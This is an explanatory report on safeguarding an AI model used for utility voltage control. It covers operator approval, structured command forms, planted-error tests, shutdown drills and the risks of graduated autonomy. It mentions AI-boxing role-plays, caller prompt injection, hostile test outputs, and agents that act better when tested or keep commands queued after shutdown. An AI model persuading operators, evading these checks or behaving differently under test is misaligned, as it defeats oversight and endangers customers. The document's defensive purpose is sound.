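The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it supplied more information. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were poor at noticing which persuaders made more false claims.

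This is direct evidence that a narrower channel reduces an AI's influence over people, though modestly. Cutting the messages by about 80% and slowing them down removed only about 30% of the effect. The restricted AI still changed opinions by nearly 10 points, as much as a coached champion did. A voice interface may not restrict an AI as much, because someone speaking at 150 words a minute says about 240 words in the time a debater took to write 54.

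The study doesn't show how often a trained operator would approve a bad setting. Its participants were online volunteers with little to lose, and they discussed political opinions, which no instrument can settle, whereas an operator can look at a meter. But an operator might talk to the same model every day for years and come to trust it, and the study didn't test the effect of repeated conversations. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but the effect wouldn't have to last for an operator to approve a bad setting, since approval takes only a minute.

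According to the Alignment Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in five informal role-plays and Justin Corwin did so in 26, and many but not all of the gatekeepers let the AI out. The players were not a random sample, no real AI took part, and Yudkowsky has not published his transcripts, so we can't estimate from these results how often a trained operator would give in.

The utility could restrict its model to a few spoken templates, such as "Feeder seven. Present setting nine. Recommended setting twelve." The model would choose only the numbers, and conventional software would produce the speech. The model could not argue for a recommendation, so the operator would have to find the reasons for it elsewhere, preferably in the meter readings.

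### Imitated voices

People also use voices to identify each other, and AI can now imitate a particular person's voice well enough to deceive a colleague. In an indictment made public on 5 November 2026, US prosecutors accused three men of taking part in a fraud that stole about $129 million from businesses between July 2024 and February 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud*, members of the group used AI to imitate chief executives on calls to employees who could approve large payments. The impostor then referred the employee to a second impostor, who posed as a lawyer, usually under a real lawyer's name, and confirmed the deal.

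No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The indictment lists six successful thefts totaling about $32 million. Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026) reports that the victims included two US hospital systems, which together lost nearly $7.8 million.

The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its figures for 2025. It received 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That total includes fraud using fake profiles, documents and videos as well as voices. In business email compromise, criminals typically pose as an executive or supplier to get a payment from a company. Cases of this kind that involved AI-generated emails or cloned voices cost businesses more than $30 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud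 makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts total losses from business email compromise in 2025 at $3 billion, so the confirmed AI cases account for about 1%. The true share could be higher, because victims may not realise that a voice was artificial. The alleged $129 million fraud averages about $77 million a year, more than twice the FBI's 2025 total for confirmed AI cases, though many of the fraud's victims were outside the United States.

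Someone could use a fake voice to get into a control system as well as a bank account. The utility's engineers closed the supplier's maintenance login except during agreed repairs. A caller who sounds like the control-room manager could ask a technician to open it for an urgent repair. The technician should therefore not accept a familiar voice as proof of identity.

### Calling back

A call-back is the simplest defence. The technician ends the call, looks up the manager's number in the company directory and rings it. This works because an impostor who imitates the manager's voice usually can't receive calls to the manager's number.

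The technician must not use a number that the caller supplied. In the alleged $129 million fraud, employees got a second confirmation, but from someone the false executive had chosen. Similarly, the chair of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the parent company's chief executive, then a call from someone imitating a lawyer. The fraudsters controlled both channels. According to Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, the bank lost €95 million, of which the authorities have recovered about €53 million.

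A second channel is useful only if the person checking the request chooses it, using contact details the company had before the request arrived. For a large payment, the accounts office could require approval in its own payment system from someone who wasn't on the call. A similar separation of duties helped a New York investment bank named in the indictment, where an employee authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million but the back office stopped it before the money left.

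A personal question can also expose an impostor. According to CIOL's *AI Becomes A Weapon as Cyberattacks Jump 18% Globally In 2025*, fraudsters who imitated the head of Ferrari gave up after an executive asked something only the real boss would know. But a company can't rely on every employee to think of a good question, and an impostor may have researched the answer.

These cases show how the checks can work, but there are too few to tell how often they succeed. A company can make success more likely by promising not to punish anyone who delays an urgent request while calling back to verify it. It should also treat any demand for secrecy as a reason to check, since Help Net Security reports that one of the accused had a script with lines meant to stop victims from talking to colleagues.

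A call-back takes a few minutes, which is acceptable for checking a new supplier's bank details but far too long for an air traffic controller separating two aircraft. The phone system may also fail at the same time as the equipment it is supposed to check, so the utility needs a procedure for when nobody answers. For a maintenance login, the safe default is to keep the login disabled.

### Fixed wording and read-back

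Calling back confirms who is speaking, but the listener may still misunderstand the instruction. A crew member who says "take seven down" might want the voltage on feeder 7 lowered or its power switched off. Freestone argues that natural language is badly suited to commands because many expressions have several meanings and listeners rely on context to choose between them. He cites the Charge of the Light Brigade, a disastrous British cavalry attack in the Crimean War, as an example of the harm a vague order can cause. Armed forces reduce the problem with phonetic alphabets, standard vocabulary and set formats for orders.

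The utility could require crews to say "feeder seven, set voltage, one two" or "feeder seven, disconnect". Fixed wording makes a missing or unusual word easier to notice, but a correctly worded instruction can still be wrong. In a test by Ghazanfari and colleagues, models followed controllers' phrasing well but often gave the wrong instruction.

Read-back catches some of the remaining errors. In air traffic control, the pilot repeats an instruction, the controller listens and corrects any mistake, and then the pilot acts. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to turn right to heading 270. A complete read-back includes the turn, its direction, the heading and the aircraft's call sign. A filler word such as "ehm" in the read-back does no harm, but if the heading is missing, the controller can't verify that the aircraft will fly in the correct direction.

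Controllers sometimes miss a wrong read-back because they hear what they expect to hear. A model could serve as a second listener. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a system in which a language model detected two errors by a pilot that a simpler component had accepted. The pilot had repeated "heading 330" as "30" and added a digit to the call sign. The model also accepted a correct but differently worded read-back that the simpler component had rejected. These individual examples don't establish how many errors such a system would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

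Read-back confirms only that both people have the same instruction, which may still be bad. For complicated requests, Freestone recommends a back briefing, in which the listener explains in different words what will happen. The utility's system might say, "Feeder seven will go from setting nine to setting twelve, which will raise the voltage by about five volts. Customers stay connected." This takes longer than repeating the number, but a caller who meant to lower the voltage would be more likely to notice the mistake. Freestone points out that even a correct back briefing doesn't guarantee that the system will do what it described.

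### Turning speech into a short command

The utility can prevent part of that failure by generating the back briefing from the command that its software is about to pass on. If a language model wrote the two separately, it could tell the caller "setting twelve" and pass on setting 2. A safer arrangement has five steps:

1. The speech recogniser writes down what the caller said.
2. The language model fills in a form with three fields: the feeder, the action and, if needed, the setting.
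3. Conventional software rejects the form if a field is missing or contains anything outside the permitted list.
4. The same software reads the completed form back in fixed words, and the caller confirms or corrects it.
5. The operator sees the form beside independent meter readings and decides whether to act.

A voltage request that names one of 200 feeders and one of 16 settings has 3,200 possible forms, so it carries less than 12 bits, however long the caller talks. If a caller tries to give the model hidden instructions, the worst they can get through this route is a request on the permitted list. As long as the model has no other connections, they can't make it reveal a password or open the maintenance login.

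Freestone notes that structured input reduces the flexibility that makes language models attractive, and doesn't stop every attempt to manipulate them. A clear form can also contain a wrong entry, as it did when Citigroup's trader typed 58 million into the wrong field. The read-back should therefore include a consequence that conventional software has calculated, such as the change in voltage or the number of homes that will lose power.

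Freestone would go further and keep language models out of high-stakes work. He recommends limiting them to tasks such as summarising and translation, forbidding agents to issue orders, and requiring a person to approve any output that leads to outside action. He argues from the nature of language and from known attacks, but doesn't measure how well the safeguards work. He may also be too pessimistic about speech, since air traffic controllers and pilots have long used it for dangerous work by keeping to fixed wording and repeating instructions back. But they are trained people who answer for their mistakes, and Freestone is right that a model can't be held responsible in the same way.

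The utility can sensibly decide which requests the model handles alone by considering what a misheard word could do. If a crew asks when a replacement part will arrive, the model can answer by itself. If a crew asks for feeder 11 to be disconnected and the recogniser transcribes "seven", the form will pass every software check, because both feeders are on the list. The read-back gives the crew a chance to catch the error, but someone standing beside a noisy road might miss it. Before touching the line, the crew should test it for voltage with their own instrument, which will show that feeder 11 is still live.

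## Testing whether the safeguards work

The utility should test its safeguards before relying on them. Until it does, it can only guess how many bad settings its operators and hard limit will stop.

The utility runs four tests. It plants errors for the operators to find, tries to send forbidden outputs through the interface, times a shutdown, and checks the logs for approvals made too fast for the operators to have reviewed them. Before testing, the utility should decide which results would stop the deployment.

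### Planted errors

A planted error is a wrong recommendation that the utility inserts to see whether the reviewer catches it. Airports have long done something similar with baggage screeners. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software planted it. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. Airports typically add these images to 1% to 4% of bags.

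Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. The screeners caught 79% of the real items and, in the later years, about 90% of the planted images.

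Airport screeners who found more planted images also found more real items, so the planted images were useful for comparing screeners. But results on planted images overstated how many real threats the screeners would catch. Some planted images look artificial, and screeners may learn to recognise images that the airport reuses.

The utility could plant errors like this:

1. The software replaces the model's recommendation with a wrong one, such as setting 4 on a hot afternoon or "no change" while the voltage is falling. It leaves the meter readings as they are.
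2. The operator approves or rejects the recommendation.
3. The software blocks the command, tells the operator that it was a test, and shows the real recommendation.
4. The log records the answer, the time taken and the hour of the shift.

The engineers should first use test equipment to confirm that the software always blocks the command. Otherwise, the test could burn out the motors. They should also sometimes plant two errors in a row, because operators may otherwise assume that whatever follows a planted error is safe.

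The airport planted images in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, the utility would plant about 8 errors among its 288 recommendations a day, or about 3 in an eight-hour shift. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener allowed a rough comparison if the images were hard enough. One operator would need about 36 shifts to see that many. Decisions about individual staff, such as who needs retraining, required 214 images on average. The utility should therefore start by judging its operators as a group.

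The utility should plant some errors in the last hour of the night, when the voltage operator has been watching for a long time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which X-ray screeners with a high workload began to miss more after ten minutes, then got worse at an increasing rate. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. A voltage operator's task is less intense than a screener's, but the shift is much longer.

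The utility should also count how often operators reject good recommendations, since someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error. It should keep planting errors after the model goes live. People are more likely to miss something they rarely see, so operators who see 8 planted errors a day may be more alert than they would be otherwise.

Suppose the utility's safety argument assumes that operators miss no more than 20% of dangerous recommendations. If they miss exactly 20 out of 100 planted errors, the true rate could still be as high as 28%. The utility therefore stops the deployment if either the day shift or the night shift misses more than 13 out of 100. Operators with a true miss rate of 20% would miss 13 or fewer only about 5% of the time.

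### Outputs outside the permitted list

The engineers next replace the model with a test program written to break the rules. It sends 0, 17, −3, 12.5, a blank, a page of text, and "12" followed by a command to open the breaker. It also sends setting 16 at 3 a.m., when the software should refuse it, and permitted settings faster than the rate limit allows. The engineers then send the same outputs through every other path on their list.

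The software that receives an AI's commands is easier to test than a person. As Zhu and Cai point out, a structured command names an action and its values, so the software can check each of them. It should also return the same result for the same input under the same conditions. If it accepts even one forbidden output from the AI, the deployment stops until the engineers fix the defect and repeat the whole test.

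They should also run the test with each data source disconnected in turn, because a missing price feed disabled two of Citigroup's safeguards at once. If the software can't determine how high demand is, it should reject settings that are safe only when demand is high.

The hard limit needs a separate test at the regulator. The engineers feed the regulator's controller a measurement of 126 volts and command a higher setting. The controller must reject the command. They also replay 1,000 dangerous recommendations from a simulator and count how many the limit allows. Some will get through, such as settings that are too low. If 50 do, the limit lets through 5%.

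### Shutdown and fallback drills

In a drill on a day of moderate demand, a supervisor switches off the model without warning the operator. An observer records when the operator notices, when the conventional controller takes over, and when the voltage returns to its normal range. If the time to harm is 20 minutes, the voltage has to return to that range in less than 20 minutes in every drill.

A drill can reveal conflicts between safeguards that each seem sensible alone. The utility's fallback starts after the model misses two recommendations in a row, which takes ten minutes. If the regulator can move by only one setting every 15 minutes, going from setting 9 to setting 12 takes at least another half hour. The utility would fail the drill because of a limit it had added for safety. It could fix this by letting the conventional controller move the regulator faster than the model can, while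 keeping the 126-volt limit for both.

The deployment should also stop if the operator needs the supplier's help to switch the model off, or if the conventional controller can't hold the voltage. If the model is an agent, the engineers should check for another hour that nothing is still running, since the agent may have queued commands or started other programs.

The fallback may have to last much longer than a drill. In July 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with Australia on isolating OT during a serious cyber incident. Earlier advice from the same initiative, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, calls for plans that allow safe operation in isolation "for weeks to months". TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* says operators should assume that the internet, their suppliers and their service providers may be unreliable. A model that runs in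 a supplier's cloud could therefore become unavailable when the utility is busiest. Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a law firm's summary, says CISA wants companies to practise the change to manual operation in exercises and drills, not only document it.

The utility could unplug the supplier's connection and run one feeder without the model for a week. For part of that week, the operators should set the voltage by hand. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) likewise recommends regular training and manual problem-solving.

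### Approvals too fast to be real

The approval log shows how long each recommendation was on the screen before the operator approved it. A proper check takes about 45 seconds. To find the shortest time a full check can take, the engineers ask experienced operators to check 50 recommendations as quickly as they can without skipping a meter. If nobody can check one in less than 10 seconds, any faster approval counts as no review.

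If 40% of approvals take less than 10 seconds, which is too fast for a real review, and operators miss 20% of the dangerous recommendations they review, the real miss rate is 40% + (60% × 20%), or 52%. This is far above the 20% in the safety argument, so the deployment should stop. To stay under 20%, the utility would need almost no approvals without review, or operators who miss much less when they review.

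A recommendation of "no change" on a quiet night may reasonably need only a glance, so the engineers should time those approvals separately. Operators can also approve slowly without checking anything, so the log should record whether they opened the substation reading. If the log looks good but operators still miss planted errors, the utility should trust the planted-error results over the log.

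### How the failures combine

The utility can use these measurements to estimate how often a harmful setting will reach the feeder. Suppose 0.1% of the model's 288 daily recommendations are harmful. That is 0.288 a day, or about one every three and a half days. If the operator misses 20% of these and the hard limit lets through 5% of what the operator misses, the feeder receives 0.288 × 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.00288, harmful settings a day. That is an average of one every 347 days.

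| Case | Harmful settings per day | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alert operator | 0.288 × 20% × 5% = 0.00288 | 347 days |
| Tired operator who misses 70% | 0.288 × 70% × 5% = 0.01008 | 99 days |
| Alert operator, but one fault defeats both safeguards in 10% of dangerous cases | 0.288 × (10% + 90% × 20% × 5%) = 0.0314 | 32 days |

In the last row, 10% of dangerous recommendations pass straight through. Both safeguards work as before on the other 90%, and 1% of those get through. The common cause lets through more dangerous recommendations than the tired operator does, even though it affects only one in ten.

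For example, a technician might load the same wrong calibration file into the regulator's controller and the substation meter, so that both read 4 volts too low. When the actual voltage was 130, both would read 126, so the controller would allow it and the operator would approve it.

Multiplying 20% by 5% is valid only if the hard limit is no more likely to fail when the operator does. If a common cause affects 10% of dangerous cases, even a perfect operator would lengthen the interval only from 32 days to 35. Halving the share of common-cause cases would lengthen it to 58 days. The utility should therefore pay for separate calibration, or a meter from another manufacturer, before it pays for more training.

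The 10% also has to come from a test. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes one way to start. It pairs an AI agent that runs a small simulated grid with a second program that alters the readings the agent receives. The more often the program interferes, the more often the agent changes its action, and the further its choices fall from the best one. The test also shows which readings matter most. The utility could falsify those readings in its own simulator, with a real operator at the screen and a copy of the regulator's controller attached, and count how often one false reading defeats both the operator and the controller.

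### How little a short test proves

If operators catch all 60 errors in a short trial, the result is still just about compatible with a true miss rate of 5%. At that rate, they would have about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of catching all 60.

According to the statistical rule of three, if something doesn't happen in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 60 trials, that limit is 5%. To show that operators miss less than 1% of planted errors, the utility would need to plant 300 and have operators catch them all.

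Under this rule, rare harm requires even more testing. To show that harmful settings reach the feeder no more than once every 347 days, the utility would need about 1,040 days of operation, nearly three years, without one. A 30-day pilot is almost useless for this purpose. It would pass without a harmful setting 92% of the time if the true interval were 347 days, and 39% of the time if the common-cause fault reduced the interval to 32 days.

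The utility tests each safeguard separately with its own planted errors because it can plant 100 in two weeks, whereas the model would take almost a year to produce 100 dangerous recommendations. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates to estimate how often they all fail is justified only if the utility has also tested for common causes that could make several fail together. The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Results from 60 planted errors in April are weak evidence of how operators will perform in an August heatwave with three alarms sounding.

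### When many operators use AI

A feeder can pass every test and still contribute to a problem that appears only when other companies install similar models. In the RAND working paper *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (2025), Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues simulated how this might happen on a power grid.

The model has two types of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce, and aggregators decide how much demand to take on for groups of customers. Each tries to improve its own result, but all of them do worse when production and demand don't match. At each step, one randomly chosen operator sets a new level, unless a communications fault has cut it off. The operator usually picks an option that is good for itself, but occasionally a poor one.

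The simulation represents AI as an ability to consider more options and does not use real AI. Operators without AI can choose only levels close to their current one, while those with AI can choose any level. Tapia and colleagues ran the simulation 50 times for each setting, with 1,000 steps per run, and increased the number of AI-enabled operators of each type from 1 to 12.

When only a few operators had AI, the combined result for all operators rose steadily and stayed close to the best possible. As more operators had AI, the result rose faster, but it later dropped to a much worse level in more of the runs. In the version based on the original model, no run that settled at this level recovered. An operator with every option available could make a large mistake that the next operators often couldn't make up for. Operators without AI also made mistakes, but these were small enough for others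 to correct.

Tapia and colleagues also gave the AI-enabled operators other advantages one at a time, including faster decisions, more reliable communications and a better chance of picking the best option. None of these caused the same decline. Restricting all operators to options near the present level made the grid stable again, but its final result was worse than with a few unrestricted AI-enabled operators.

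The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and its findings come from a single model. Tapia and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the results of the earlier study they built on, and their simulation doesn't include overloaded lines or cascading failures. The simulation therefore can't predict how many AI-enabled operators a real grid could tolerate, but it does show how a grid can work well, in RAND's words, "until a critical mass of AI-enabled operators begins to take hold".

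Testing each site separately would miss this, because each company would test its model while the others still used conventional methods. The grid did well in that setting, with only one AI-enabled operator. Twelve companies could each pass such a test without anyone having tested the grid with all 12 models in use.

The utility can address the same problem among its own 200 feeders. It could simulate all of them together with the transmission lines that supply them, then install the model on 1 feeder, then 10, 50 and 200. At each stage, it would check whether the total power drawn had begun to swing or the regulators were moving more often. It could also limit each recommendation to the settings next to the current one.

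The utility can't see what neighbouring companies are doing, though. RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electric system, and set up sandboxes where companies can test AI before connecting it to the grid. A shared sandbox would be the natural place to run several companies' models at once.

### How safeguards loosen

Test results also go out of date, usually because of small decisions that seem reasonable at the time. After a quiet winter, the utility adds an "approve all" button for night shifts. In spring, customers near the end of the line complain about low voltage, so an engineer raises the hard limit from 126 volts to 128. In summer, a manager sees that the model has caused no trouble and assigns each operator ten feeders instead of five.

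Suppose the button and the extra feeders raise the operators' miss rate from 20% to 70%, and the higher limit lets through 15% of dangerous recommendations instead of 5%. The changes to the operators' work alone would shorten the average interval between harmful settings from 347 days to 99, and the higher limit alone would shorten it to 116. Together they would shorten it to 33 days, because the two increases multiply. The engineer and the manager each know about only part of the change, and the model is the same as before.

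These changes can look safe because months may pass before anything goes wrong. To prevent this, the utility could make one person responsible for the whole calculation and require that person's signature before anyone changes a limit, a staffing level or the approval screen. Temporary changes should expire automatically. With an expiry date, Citigroup might have reviewed its raised trading threshold before the 2022 accident.

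### Relaxing approval as the record grows

Some loosening of safeguards is deliberate. In 2026, AI developers and safety researchers have increasingly favoured "graduated autonomy", in which a company requires fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable. People would still make decisions at fixed points, depending on how risky, sensitive and hard to reverse each action is.

Requiring approval for fewer actions may reduce approval fatigue and so improve the remaining reviews. It also doesn't have to mean that people pay less attention. Anthropic has found that experienced users of its agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agents more often.

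The main objection is that a good record is weak evidence about rare events. Zhu and Cai make this point about AI systems that run laboratory experiments, where a few successful demonstrations can't show how often a rare hazard will occur. Suppose the utility's model makes 8,640 recommendations in 30 days and none is dangerous. By the rule of three, it could still make a dangerous one as often as every ten days. If the 30 days were in spring, the record also doesn't cover a heatwave, when a wrong setting does the most damage.

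A clean record may also make the model look safer than it is. If nothing bad happened because operators rejected four dangerous settings, those rejections are evidence that the model still needs human approval. The utility should count all the model's recommendations, including those the operators rejected. A general-purpose agent is harder to test because it may behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it.

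A good record can justify relaxing approval where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. The utility could let the model move the regulator by one setting within the normal range, since an operator or the conventional controller can undo that in minutes. It should keep approval for anything that disconnects customers, however good the record is, because one mistake could do too much harm and the record is too short to justify that risk.

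It should also work out how well the remaining safeguards would have to perform. Without an operator's approval, the hard limit alone would let through 5% of the 0.288 dangerous recommendations a day, or one harmful setting every 69 days. To get back to one every 347 days, the limit would have to let through only 1%. If the engineers can't achieve that, the model should not be given active control, even if it has never made a visible mistake.

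### Conditions for each kind of use

Zhu and Cai suggest that AI systems controlling physical equipment should move from simulation to hardware trials with conservative limits, then to supervised use, then to tests with deliberate faults and conflicting sensor readings, and only after that to longer periods unattended. The utility can apply the same idea to its feeder. Each row of the table adds to the conditions in the rows above it, and the figures are the utility's own.

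| Use | What the model may do | Conditions for starting | When to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Analyse data for reports, with no effect on live decisions | Data leaves through a one-way link, and engineers find no other path from the model to the equipment | Anyone finds an unlisted connection |
| Advisory | Recommend a setting, which the operator enters by hand | Operators have an independent reading and miss at most 13 of 100 planted errors on each shift; the slowest fallback drill takes less than 20 minutes | Operators fail a later round of planted errors, or the fallback can't hold the voltage |
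| Approval-gated | Prepare a command that the equipment carries out once the operator approves it | The interface refuses every forbidden output, even with data missing; the hard limit works at the regulator; tests with false readings show how often one fault defeats both safeguards | Instant approvals push the estimated miss rate above 20%, or someone changes a limit without repeating the tests |
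| Active | Change the setting by one step without approval | The harm is acceptable even if nobody is watching; the hard limit passes at most 1% of dangerous settings; the fallback starts automatically; a simulation of all 200 feeders stays stable | The model leaves the conditions it was tested in, an independent meter disagrees, or total demand begins to swing |
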